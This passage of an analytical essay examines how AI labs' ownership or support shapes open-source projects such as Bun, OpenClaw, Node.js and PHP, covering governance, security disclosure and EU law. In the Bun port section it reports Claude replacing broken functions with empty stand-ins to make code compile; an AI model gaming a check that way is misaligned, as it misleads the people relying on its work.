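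In September 2022, Meta moved PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build and train models, to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on its first board. Under PyTorch's technical rules, maintainer posts go to individuals, and none are reserved for companies. Yet Soumith Chintala, a Meta engineer, remained the maintainer with the final say until November 2025, when he left Meta and stepped down from PyTorch.

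PyTorch's rules did not require him to give up the role when he changed jobs. In practice, leading a project that size is a full-time job that an employer has to be willing to pay for. PyTorch avoided a crisis when he left because it had several other core maintainers and the foundation already held the project's name. OpenClaw also has other maintainers, but whether a foundation holds its name is not public.

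### What a foundation can and cannot prevent

Suppose a lab employs four of Tablepull's five maintainers, all but Marek, while a foundation owns the project's repository, package name and trademark. The lab may still sell a closed version, but only under another name, and users who install "tablepull" will still get the open one. The lab also can't revoke Marek's access to the repository.

However, the foundation has no obvious remedy if the lab's four employees leave a competitor's pull request unreviewed, as Ines did. It cannot order another company's staff to review code, and it would struggle to show that they had ignored the request deliberately, since unreviewed pull requests are common in every project. The foundation could replace all four, but that would leave it with only Marek, who works on the project five hours a week.

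The power to dismiss maintainers is only useful to a foundation that can replace them. This is the best argument for paid staff of the kind OpenClaw has. Six engineers could review a neglected contribution themselves, provided Steinberger can't overrule them or the board is willing to back them against him. A foundation that pays its staff mainly from the lab's donation is in a weaker position, because the lab can threaten to stop donating. Several donors giving similar amounts would reduce that risk, so it matters that the donation amounts are missing.

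Limits on members from the same employer also help. Node.js, for example, allows no more than a quarter of the voting members of its technical steering committee to share an employer. If a company exceeds that limit, some of its employees have to leave the committee. Such a rule prevents a lab from gaining a majority by hiring members, which is how it would most naturally gain one. But the rule covers only votes, so a company whose engineers do most of the work would still shape the project.

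Companies that depend on a project provide a different kind of check on its maintainer. Nvidia and Microsoft both offer products built on OpenClaw, and either could afford to maintain its own version if Steinberger began to favour OpenAI's models, as he presumably knows. This check protects large companies better than it protects a hobbyist who wants an obscure local model to work.

### How Node.js contributors got new rules

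The quarter rule came from a dispute over Node.js. Joyent, a cloud company, owned the trademark and employed Ryan Dahl, who created Node.js in 2009, as well as the project leaders who followed him. By 2014 many of the most active contributors worked elsewhere, several of them at StrongLoop, a firm that sold tools and support for Node.js. They complained that releases had nearly stopped and that Joyent alone chose who was in charge. Version 0.10 had come out in March 2013, and the next stable version, 0.12, did not come out until February 2015.

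The contributors first tried to negotiate. In October 2014 Joyent set up an advisory board, which had no power to make decisions. In December a group led by Fedor Indutny published a fork, which they called io.js because Joyent owned the original name. A technical committee ran io.js by consensus, with a limit on how many members could come from one employer. It released version 1.0 in January 2015, about six weeks after the fork was published.

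Joyent responded quickly, announcing plans in February 2015 for an independent Node.js Foundation with IBM, Microsoft and PayPal among the backers. The io.js committee voted in May to join. In September the two projects released their combined code as Node.js 4.0, keeping Joyent's name for the software. The contributors also got the rules they wanted, with a technical steering committee much like the one at io.js.

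The developers who forked Node.js succeeded because Joyent had formal control of the project but little practical control. Joyent could stop them from using the name, but it couldn't stop them from working, since other companies paid their salaries. By contrast, Anthropic employs the people best able to lead a fork of Bun, and they would have to resign first. OpenClaw is closer to Node.js in this respect, because its maintainers include employees of the Foundation, Red Hat and Tencent.

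For years after the settlement, the Node.js website still described the name as a trademark of Joyent, used with permission. A foundation can evidently run a project well for a long time without owning its name, so the uncertainty over OpenClaw's trademark isn't proof of trouble, though it would matter if the two sides fell out.

### Scoring four projects

The table below scores each project on the eight rights from the Tablepull example. A 0 means the lab can use the right by instructing its own staff, a 1 means it shares the right with others, and a 2 means it cannot use the right by itself. A question mark means there isn't enough public information to assign a score. The lab is OpenAI for OpenClaw and Astral (assuming the Astral purchase closes), and Anthropic for Bun and MCP.

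| Right | OpenClaw | Bun | Astral | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in existing code | 1: thousands of contributors | 1: outsiders keep their share | 1: outsiders keep their share | 1: many contributors |
| Licence of future versions | ?: Foundation, with unknown voting rules | 0 | 0 | 2: foundation |
| Repository administration | ?: administrators not public | 0 | 0 | 1: maintainers from several companies |
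| Right to merge | 1: several employers | 0 | 0 | 1: several employers |
| Release keys and package names | ?: holder not public | 0 | 0 | 1: other companies help run some of the libraries |
| Trademark | ?: Amantus Machina applied; later transfer unknown | 0 | 0 | 2: foundation |
| Security inbox | 1: Foundation staff and other maintainers | 0 | 0 | 1: several employers |
| Maintainers' working time | 1: OpenAI pays Steinberger; others pay the rest | 0 | 0 | 1: Anthropic paid both leads at the donation |
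| Total out of 16 | 4 to 12 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Bun and Astral each score one point because outsiders own some of their code, but under a permissive licence that ownership barely restrains the lab. MCP scores 10 because Anthropic shares technical rights and can't change the licence or name alone.

OpenClaw's range is wide because each of its four question marks could be worth anything from 0 to 2. If the Foundation holds all four rights and OpenAI has no power over its board, OpenClaw scores 12 and is more independent of its lab than MCP is. The bottom of the range is probably too low, because it assumes that Steinberger holds those rights personally and uses them as OpenAI tells him. A job at OpenAI doesn't clearly oblige him to do that.

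Adding up the scores treats every right as equally important, but everyone cares about some rights more than others. A company worried that its free tool will become a closed product should look at the licence and the trademark, where MCP is safe and OpenClaw is uncertain. Someone who wants a patch merged should care more about the merge right and the maintainers' time, and OpenClaw and MCP have the same score on those two rows.

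## What changes in the code and for outside contributors

Tablepull's direction changed when Ines joined a lab, because the lab decided how she spent her working hours. Her job also affects whose bugs she fixes first. When the team behind the lab's agent finds a bug, they message her directly, while a stranger's bug report sits among two hundred others on GitHub. The lab may give her AI tools that review contributions for her. It also decides whether Tablepull keeps sending money to the volunteer who maintains the PDF reader it depends on.

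Bun is the best case for checking how much of this happens. Its code changed enormously in the year after Anthropic bought it. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, and the creator of the programming language he gave up have both described the changes at length.

### What Bun promised, and what it left open

Besides keeping the licence and the team, Bun's developers promised in December 2025 to keep the roadmap focused on fast JavaScript tools, Node.js compatibility, and replacing Node.js as the default on servers. They said they would also help make Claude Code faster and smaller, and they expected to release new versions of Bun faster.

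The promises did not cover the programming language. Most of Bun was written in Zig, a young language that gives programmers close control over memory. Five months after the deal, Sumner replaced all of the Zig, about 535,000 lines, with Rust, a more widely used language with stricter rules.

His reason was memory bugs. A Zig programmer has to write code that requests memory and later releases it. If the code never releases it, the program has a leak and uses more and more memory. If the code releases the same memory twice, or keeps using it after releasing it, the program can crash. Bun made this harder than usual because its Zig code constantly handled JavaScript objects, and JavaScript cleans up its own memory automatically, so anyone writing Zig for Bun had to keep track of both systems.

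*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists thirteen bugs of this general kind from a single release and calls them a small sample. Sumner was "tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes". He didn't blame Zig, since few programs mix the two kinds of memory as Bun does.

Zig programmers write the cleanup code at each place that needs it, and they can easily miss one. Rust lets them write it once for each type of object and runs it automatically when an object goes out of use. The Rust compiler also rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it, except in passages marked "unsafe". Sumner had planned to imitate some of this in Zig with a strict style guide and helper code, but he expected the result to be awkward and to guarantee nothing.

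He estimated that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime, so he would never have done it. Instead he set aside a week to see whether Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had not yet released, could do it.

### How Claude did the port

Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that keeps the structure of the original and changes its behaviour as little as possible. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. After a trial on three files, he started translating all 1,448.

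For each task, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust code and two others looked for mistakes in it. The reviewers saw the code but not the reasoning behind it, so they had less cause to accept it. Another copy then applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies ran at once. In one case the code compiled without errors, but the reviewers noticed that Bun would release memory while a library was still using it, and that the library would then release it a second time.

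The process went wrong several times. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude were interfering with each other's uncommitted work. Later, when Sumner asked Claude to make everything compile, it replaced broken functions with empty stand-ins. He usually responded by changing the instructions and running the step again rather than repairing the code by hand.

When the compiler first checked the whole translation, it found about 16,000 errors. Claude fixed those, then worked through Bun's test suite. The tests are in TypeScript, so the team could run them unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux the suite has about 60,000 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks.

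Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026, 11 days after he started, when every test passed on all six platforms. He said he hadn't skipped or deleted any tests. To review the port, he checked that Claude's reviewers were catching real errors and read a lot of the code next to the original, though he doesn't claim to have read all of the million added lines.

The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Gergely points out in *The Pulse* that Anthropic's own cost was lower, because the company sells access to its models at a margin.

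### Three months without a stable release

Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June. In July, Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the label "Bun v1.4.0" before that version had a stable release. Other users could install a test build, but the stable version did not come out until 20 August. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* reports that Sumner had announced it for 7 July and lists several later dates that were also missed.

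The last stable version of Bun written in Zig was released on 12 May, so anyone who avoids test builds waited 100 days for bug fixes. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found from the release history that Bun had last gone a calendar month without a release in November 2022. Bun did not ship faster that summer, despite the promise that it would.

The early results were good, though. By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed all of them. One occurred because a safety check contained code that the program needed. Zig runs such checks in every build, but release builds omit the Rust equivalent, so they omitted the needed code too. The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version. When Sumner built the same small project 2,000 times in a row, memory use reached 6.7 GB in the old version and levelled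 off at 0.6 GB in the new one.

Some evidence comes from outside the company. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, had found that Bun's database connections silently stopped working after a program was paused. One of its engineers told Sumner that the Rust version handled the same failures perfectly. Sumner chose which customer to quote, but Prisma then launched a public test of its service on the Rust version.

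*Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bun has fixed more than 2,900 issues since version 1.3 and now runs 1,517 more of Node.js's own tests. Bun's new owner and its users seem to have wanted many of the same things. Some of the work clearly suits the owner. Claude Code's median processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, and Bun can now write its performance reports in a format that users can pass to a language model. But ordinary web servers also use much less memory, and the Node.js work is what Bun promised in December.

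Regular releases have resumed. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), from 4 September, fixed 202 issues. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), from 10 October, fixed another 166 and added a fast built-in TypeScript checker. Sumner presents the checker as a tool for any large TypeScript project.

### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied to Sumner's account the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He rejects the choice between a style guide and a stricter language. He argues that projects get rid of bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them, and that Bun had instead hurried from feature to feature. His example is TigerBeetle, a database also written in Zig, whose developers put in that time.

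He also argues that if the test suite failed to catch so many bugs in the Zig code, it can't be enough to check a million lines of Rust that no person has reviewed. This concern seems valid. All 19 of the known new bugs must have got past the tests, since Sumner merged the port only when every test passed. Claude's reviewers missed them as well, and a model that reviews its own work may overlook the same problems it overlooked when writing it. But a translation is easier to test than new code, because the old version shows what the new one should do. Nineteen is also a small number for a port of this size, though it counts only the bugs that people had found by July.

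Kelley is probably right that Sumner gives Rust too much credit for some of the gains. Sumner attributes a 2–5% speed-up to a technique that optimises code across languages, but Kelley replies that Zig had supported it all along. Much of the reduction in Bun's file size also came from work that had little to do with Rust, as Sumner partly concedes. These points don't affect Sumner's main argument, which was about memory.

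Sumner and Kelley contradict each other on whether the team was fuzzing Bun, which means feeding it random programs to provoke crashes. Sumner writes that the team was already doing this around the clock. Kelley writes that the team told him on calls that it was not fuzzing anything. They may be describing different periods.

Kelley's last objection, about build times, matters most to outside contributors. The Zig compiler is about as large as Bun was, and he can build it from scratch in 16 seconds and rebuild it after a small edit in 90 milliseconds. Sumner's post doesn't include these times for the Rust version of Bun, and Kelley asks for them. A volunteer who has to wait several minutes to test each edit will make fewer edits.

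Neither man is neutral. Sumner works for the company that sells Claude, and Kelley leads the language that lost its best-known user.

### What the deal caused

Several of these changes began before Anthropic acquired Bun. The memory bugs already existed, and the team was already putting Claude Code's issues first, as any supplier might for an important user, and merging many pull requests from a Claude Code bot. AI had not necessarily written most of the code, even though the bot had more merged pull requests than any other account, because it mainly fixed bugs and the human developers together may have merged far more. But Bun would probably have relied more and more on AI under any owner.

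The port is easier to attribute to the deal. Sumner used a model that outsiders couldn't get in May, and he works for the company that would otherwise have charged him for it. Lockwood notes that $15,000 a day is well beyond what many open-source maintainers can pay, and suspects that Anthropic's interest in advertising Claude played a part. Sumner presents the port as his own idea, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic asked for it.

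An independent Bun could perhaps have done the same port a few months later. Anthropic had made Fable available to everyone by July, and $165,000 is less than 1% of the $26 million Bun had raised. Still, spending it on an experiment would have been a harder decision for a company with no revenue. My best guess is that the deal brought the port forward and made the risk easier to take, but that Sumner wanted it for his own reasons.

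### The donation to Zig

While Bun was independent, Sumner set up monthly donations totalling $60,000 a year to the Zig Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the language. Kelley writes that after Anthropic bought Bun, the donations "silently stopped". The Bun team also stopped attending its monthly meeting with the foundation, without cancelling it.

The timing suggests that the deal ended the donation, but the relationship was already poor. Kelley had disagreed with Sumner for years about Bun's code quality and about what Zig should work on first. He had expected that Bun would be sold some day and that the sale would end the donations, so the foundation had prepared. He was glad when Bun left Zig, partly because the connection with Claude had brought Zig a surge of careless AI-written contributions.

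Zig therefore coped, but another upstream project might not. A founder can start a donation like this out of gratitude, and it can lapse under a new owner simply because nobody renews it. At list prices, the port cost as much as almost three years of the donation. If Tablepull's PDF reader depended on one volunteer and a similar payment, the lab could do more damage by forgetting the payment than by anything it did to Tablepull itself.

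### What an outside contributor meets at Bun

Someone who wants to improve Bun now needs to know Rust. That probably widens the pool of possible contributors, since many more programmers know Rust than Zig, although people who had learned Bun's Zig code can no longer use some of what they knew. Sumner says anyone who understood the old code will understand the new code, because it follows the original so closely.

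The larger obstacle is the number of open pull requests. Lockwood counted 1,277 from Bun's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. By mid-August, according to Piirainen, Bun had more than 5,000 open pull requests in total. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person about five months of full-time work.

Piirainen also counted about 15,800 commits by the bot in a month, compared with 790 by Sumner. Commits are a poor measure of work, because a bot may save every small step separately. But Sumner described the same trend in August, saying that most pull requests now came from Claude prompting Claude, whereas six months earlier people had done the prompting.

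This may suit users who only want a bug fixed, because they can report it and let the bot write the fix, along with a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. It is worse for someone who hopes to become a maintainer in the usual way, by sending in small fixes until the team trusts them, as Marek did at Tablepull. The bot now does many of those fixes, and a newcomer's pull request has to be noticed among thousands of others.

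It is unclear whether fewer outsiders contribute to Bun than before the deal. Bun's team thanked almost 90 GitHub accounts in the version 1.4 announcement, but the list includes Bun's own staff and covers the period since version 1.3, which came out before the deal.

### What earlier studies found about company involvement

The review by Li and colleagues covers 92 papers on companies in open source. It lists six of them under loss of volunteers, thirteen under reduced openness and four under increased visibility.

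The findings on volunteers are mixed. One study linked growing company involvement to fewer new volunteers, and another argued that volunteers may leave when companies dominate, because they stop trusting others to give as much as they take. But Zhou and colleagues found that volunteer participation rose where a company shared control with other organisations. In OpenStack, a cloud computing system, projects attracted more volunteers when the companies involved were more varied. Who controls the project seems to matter more than whether companies are present.

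In the reviewed papers, "reduced openness" mostly means that companies use their resources to steer a project's decisions. Paid developers from the same company also tend to support each other and talk among themselves, so outsiders see less of the discussion. This is not always deliberate. One paid developer in the reviewed research said his employer had not specifically requested about 90% of his open-source work.

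Projects with company involvement are also larger and better known, and have more contributors. This finding is the weakest of the three as evidence that company involvement changes a project, since companies presumably prefer to join projects that are already doing well. The papers disagree on quality. One found that companies bring better code, and another found that more company involvement is associated with poorer software design.

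None of this is strong evidence about cause. Of the 92 papers, 58 used case studies, many of them about the same few projects, such as Linux, OpenStack and those run by Apache. The papers measured effects too differently for Li and colleagues to combine the results into one estimate. The search for papers also ended in March 2023, before coding agents could fill a project's queue with pull requests.

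The general findings fit Bun badly because it had belonged to a company for years before Anthropic bought it. MySQL is a closer match, as a company-owned database that changed owners twice. Community contributions rose after Sun Microsystems bought it and fell after Oracle bought Sun. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to reputation, since contributors saw Sun, but not Oracle, as a company that gave to open source. How Anthropic and OpenAI treat one project may affect who volunteers for the next.

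### Judging Astral

Astral's sale still had to close after it was announced, so the uv and Ruff releases that followed in spring 2026 probably reflect plans Astral had already made. Changes after the closing would be better evidence of the sale's effects, especially if the team fixed problems reported by Codex staff before older ones that affect more people, or merged a smaller share of outsiders' pull requests than before.

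Both would need to be compared with the months before March. Bun was already giving priority to Claude Code's issues before the sale, so anyone who looked only at the period afterward would have wrongly blamed Anthropic's ownership. A simple count of merged pull requests could also mislead, because a team that adopts coding agents may merge far more of its own changes while accepting as many from outsiders as before.

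## How security reports and fixes are handled

Astral's ordinary bug reports are public, so anyone can check which ones its team fixes first. Security reports start out private, and many stay that way, so a lab's influence on them is harder to see. Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made PDF can make Tablepull run any command on the user's computer. She writes to the private security inbox, and Ines, who now works for a lab, reads her report.

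### From private report to public advisory

Ines first opens the researcher's PDF with the current version of Tablepull to see whether the command runs. She also has to decide whether the behaviour is a flaw, since some programs do dangerous things because their users want them to. Then she writes a fix, along with a test that fails without it, and publishes a new release. Finally, she publishes an advisory that tells users what was wrong and which version is safe. A serious flaw usually also gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a worldwide catalogue of vulnerabilities.

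OpenClaw's *Incident response* describes roughly the same steps and sorts flaws into four levels of severity. For the top two, the maintainers prepare a fixed release "as fast as practical", while less severe flaws wait for the next regular release. The document sets no deadlines, so nobody can use it to check whether OpenClaw is getting faster at fixing flaws.

A lab can help with most of this. If it pays Ines, she is more likely to be working when the report arrives. With the lab's computing power, she can test a fix on every system that Tablepull supports. AI scanners can look for similar flaws elsewhere in the code and draft the fix. OpenClaw uses OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, alongside two older ones, CodeQL and Semgrep, to catch weak changes before anyone merges them. Ines still has to decide whether a fix is worth breaking some users' programs.

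### OpenClaw's 1,309 reports

In its first months of fame, from 10 January to 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 private security reports, or about twelve a day, according to Steinberger's figures on the project's blog. GitHub counts every such report as an advisory, whatever the maintainers decide about it. The maintainers published 535 of them (41%) and closed 746 as invalid (57%), which leaves 28 neither published nor closed.

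Reports marked critical were less reliable than the rest. Of the 109 marked critical, the maintainers published 14 and closed 95 (87%) as invalid. They closed 54% of the other 1,200. Steinberger gives "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" as a typical bad report. RCE, or remote code execution, means that an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine, but OpenClaw users install the agent so that it will run commands.

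The curl project, which makes a program for transferring data over the internet, had the same problem as OpenClaw. In January its maintainers stopped paying rewards for security reports because so many sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could use.

A closed report may still be right about what the software does. OpenClaw's written policy on expected behaviour assumes one trusted person per agent. If someone reports that a second person sharing an agent can use its tools, the maintainers can close the report as describing normal behaviour. That rule is reasonable, but a company whose staff share an agent might still want to know about the shared access. The maintainers are also judging reports about their own software, and outsiders can't check the closed ones. Handling 535 published flaws in 111 days, or nearly five a day, is a lot of real work, however many invalid reports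 also came in.

These totals can't show how much OpenAI helped, because it hired Steinberger 36 days into the period and he doesn't split the figures at that date. If 600 of the reports came before the hire, the rate fell afterward from about 17 a day to 9, but if only 300 did, it rose from about 8 a day to 13. Steinberger writes that the number of incoming reports "has dropped significantly" and credits the work on making OpenClaw safer, but he gives no monthly figures. An outsider could count published advisories by month, but only the project could include the closed ones.

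Even a monthly series would be hard to interpret. OpenClaw was becoming famous as the count began, and researchers build reputations by finding flaws in famous software, so attention probably raised the number. It may have fallen later because people had already found the easy flaws, or because the written policy discouraged some of the weaker reporters.

OpenAI was also one of several companies that helped. Nvidia contributed engineering time early on, Microsoft and GitHub helped through a fund for open-source security, and Atlassian and Tencent supplied maintainers. Some of these companies began helping after the hire, so anyone comparing the project before and after it would mistakenly credit OpenAI with their work.

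The time from report to fix would be a better measure, but OpenClaw doesn't seem to publish it, and it is hard to work out from individual cases. For example, GCVE (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities, lists an OpenClaw flaw that let a program declare itself an administrator. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.3.31, which presumably came out on 31 March, and the entry appeared on 28 April. Users therefore had about four weeks to update before this entry drew attention to the flaw. The entry doesn't record when the flaw was reported, so we can't tell from it how long the fix took.

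### The faulty April releases

A security fix only protects people who install it, and in late April many OpenClaw users had good reason not to update. From version 2026.4.24, the program ran slowly for some people and got stuck repairing its plugins for others. Connections to Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp also got worse. By version 2026.4.29 the trouble was obvious, and OpenClaw (2026) published an apology. Some users had gone back to older versions and presumably lost any security fixes released after those versions.

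The trouble came partly from an attempt to improve security. After a series of attacks through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Steinberger wanted OpenClaw to depend on less outside code, so he began moving features out of the core program into plugins that people install separately. For several releases the move was half finished, and the program spent its start-up time checking and repairing the pieces.

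Ten weeks after OpenAI hired him, Steinberger also blamed the way he ran the project, which he called "still too founder-driven", with too much of the release and review work left to him. OpenAI was helping to build a team by then, but the hire alone had evidently not made the project less dependent on one person. An OpenClaw Foundation employee later began sharing the releases, and someone now has to sign off each one.

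On 10 April, a manager asked Jesse, an Atlassian security engineer, to drop everything else and maintain OpenClaw full-time. *How I Accidentally Ended Up Helping Secure OpenClaw* (Jesse, 2026) describes a project with 15 to 20 core maintainers, many of whom also had day jobs, and code that was almost entirely AI-generated. Maintainers could push changes directly and without restriction to the main branch, the copy of the code that releases come from.

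One maintainer, or an attacker who had stolen that maintainer's account, could change OpenClaw without anyone else looking at the change. Steinberger says OpenClaw now runs its full tests on every pull request, but those tests would not stop a direct push, which doesn't go through a pull request. Jesse admits that this seems "really scary" but expects most software to go the same way, and found OpenClaw less alarming on closer inspection. Jesse had been there only a month and was by then part of the team, so this assessment is not independent. The maintainers had not yet found a good way to handle the amount of AI-written code they had to check.

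### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic for a large part of the web. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL disclosed in April 2014, let attackers read passwords and private keys from servers. The project had no full-time developers at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. A new Linux Foundation programme then paid for two full-time developers and a code audit, and other donations paid for two more developers.

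In *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, Walden (2020) found that the rate of commits to OpenSSL more than tripled after Heartbleed. It rose from 60.4 a month before (11,905 commits over 197 months) to 194.7 a month after (13,238 over 68 months).

Because a 16-year average can hide an existing trend, Walden fitted one line to monthly commits in the 50 months before Heartbleed and another to the 50 months after, then measured the gap between them at April 2014. Monthly commits jumped by about 122, from 46, with no clear upward trend beforehand.

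The number of known flaws in OpenSSL rose too, from an average of four a year to about thirty a year between 2014 and 2016. It fell to about seven a year from 2017 to 2019, and those flaws were less severe on average. Only five of the 91 flaws from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The rest were older and were found once people started looking for them. This is a good reason not to treat OpenClaw's 535 published advisories as proof that the project is unusually unsafe.

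From July 2014, OpenSSL also required a core team member to approve every change, and from 2017 each change needed two approvals. OpenClaw had paid help in spring 2026 but no such rule. A second approval slows each change, and this would burden OpenClaw's maintainers more than it did OpenSSL's because OpenClaw had about 4,000 open pull requests in May.

Many more people contributed to OpenSSL after Heartbleed, but most of them (331 of 554, or 59.7%) made only one commit. A few of the 554 had been active before, so the share among newcomers may be slightly different. Before Heartbleed, 51 people had made commits, ten of them only one. That count may be too low, because older version control systems often recorded who added a patch rather than who wrote it. Even so, a crisis seems to attract many one-time contributors, and a project still needs regular staff to review what they send.

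Walden can't separate the effects of the money, the publicity and the new rules, because all three followed the same event. But the study suggests that a neglected project can improve quickly without being sold. Part of the money came through a Linux Foundation programme, and no company took over OpenSSL in return.

### How OpenAI helped PHP without hiring anyone

PHP is a programming language that runs more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. It limits how much memory one visitor's request may use. If a request hit that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run commands on the server.

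The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay in fixing one PHP flaw "a structural failure". A developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while working on something else. The security team found several possible solutions, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree. Nobody knew of a way to exploit the flaw, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

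OpenAI became involved through a programme it launched in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers from outside firms use OpenAI's models to look for flaws in open-source projects. The projects get credits to use the models and, under certain conditions, access to Codex Security. The engineers check every finding before it reaches a maintainer, because the models still produce many false alarms.

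That check matters because the teams are small. In 94% of the widely used projects covered by research OpenAI cited, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Trail of Bits, which helped launch the programme, reported in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that the first week produced 64 pull requests and 51 public issues across 19 projects. Without the check, the maintainers would have had to sort the false alarms from the real flaws themselves.

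Calif, another security firm, began its audit of PHP on 30 July. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server through the memory flaw. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, followed on 24 August. PHP released its fixes on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report, although several people worked on them full-time and eventually through weekends. The hard choices that had delayed the work in 2024 remained, but everyone now agreed that the problem was urgent.

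It isn't clear how much the AI helped, and OpenAI's most useful contribution may have been paying experts to look for flaws. Krazit (2026) notes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the programme gave PHP access to security models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. But Calif made its own discovery using only models that anyone could use, and it thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*.

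AI has also given PHP's maintainers more security reports to read. Between July and mid-October they published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. They use AI to check reports and to group those with the same cause, but "a person makes every call". Smaller PHP projects also get careless AI-written reports, and in May the PHP Foundation (2026) set up a team to help sort through them. The team begins *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (PHP Foundation, 2026) by reassuring maintainers that a private report is "a head start" and that they decide what happens next.

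OpenAI took charge of some of the coordination, and says in its *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October that it "led a coalition" for two months, while PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. The maintainers kept control of the code, the name and the security inbox throughout. A lab can evidently do a lot for a project's security without employing its maintainers.

Hiring a maintainer still has one advantage: someone is available after the audit ends. PHP could act on Calif's report because its foundation already paid developers. If Tablepull had received the same report before the lab hired Ines, she would have had ten free hours a week to deal with it. For a project that small, a grant to pay for her time might help more than another scanner.

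### Who learns of a flaw first

People who know about an unfixed flaw usually agree to an embargo, which means keeping the flaw secret until the fix is ready. The PHP project gave its patch in advance to distributors, companies that package PHP for their own users, so that they could update those users as soon as the flaws became public. The embargo almost lasted as planned, but on 20 October the two CVE numbers began to circulate online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack.

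The next morning Chainguard, one of the distributors, shipped the fix to its own users before PHP's public release. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the PHP Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified releasing it early. ericlbarnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up. If that is right, Chainguard protected its customers by putting other PHP users at greater risk.

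A lab that owns a tool its rivals use could be tempted to fix its own product first whenever someone reports a serious flaw in the tool. Claude Code ships with its own copy of Bun, which Anthropic can update before the public release, as it did with the Rust version. If someone privately reported a serious flaw in Bun, Anthropic could fix Claude Code on Monday and release the new Bun on Friday. In between, attackers could compare the old and new Claude Code to work out what had changed, while competitors that use Bun, such as OpenCode and FactoryAI, would have no fix to install.

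There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done this, and it would damage Bun's reputation if anyone noticed. A milder form of favouritism is more likely. Even without thinking about competitors, Anthropic's staff might treat a flaw as urgent if it affects Claude Code, but leave one in Bun's database clients for the next normal release.

There is some evidence that competitors behave well towards each other. OpenAI's researchers found and reported five exploitable flaws in Google's V8 engine, and Google fixed three of them within days of their introduction. Wiz used both Google's and OpenAI's models on PHP. But in these cases a lab was telling a project's owner about a flaw, whereas an owner that has to warn its competitors gains a little from every day it waits.

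After the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that under this plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. That rule is sensible for PHP, whose maintainers don't work for OpenAI. But once OpenAI owns Astral, the maintainers of uv will be its employees, and the same rule would let OpenAI decide when Anthropic hears about a flaw in uv. A published list of who gets early warnings, with the same terms for competitors, would be a better safeguard.

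Companies other than labs may also get early access to vulnerability information. Steinberger says Tencent has "a direct vulnerability-sync line" between OpenClaw and its security team, but he doesn't explain whether Tencent mainly sends information or receives it. If Tencent receives warnings before the public does, a small company running OpenClaw is at a disadvantage regardless of who employs Steinberger.

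### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, turns some of these customs into legal duties. Most of these duties fall on manufacturers, which are companies that supply software or devices commercially in the EU under their own name. The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. People who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under the Act.

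| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting flaws that attackers are using | Since 11 September 2026 | If it helps develop the software; apparently from 11 December 2027 |
| Other security duties, from 11 December 2027 | Secure design; fixes throughout a support period, normally at least five years; details published once a fix is out | A written security policy; cooperation with regulators |
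| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

A manufacturer that learns of such an attack has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The date when stewards must start reporting is less certain than the others, because the Act's reporting rules took effect early but the article that extends them to stewards did not.

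Anthropic is presumably the manufacturer of Claude Code, so it would have to report a flaw in Bun that attackers exploit to break into Claude Code. Its status as the owner of Bun, which it gives away, is less clear. The Act exempts free software that isn't supplied commercially, but a company that uses a free product to make money from other services can count as commercial. The OpenClaw Foundation looks more like a steward, since it supports software that other companies build into their products.

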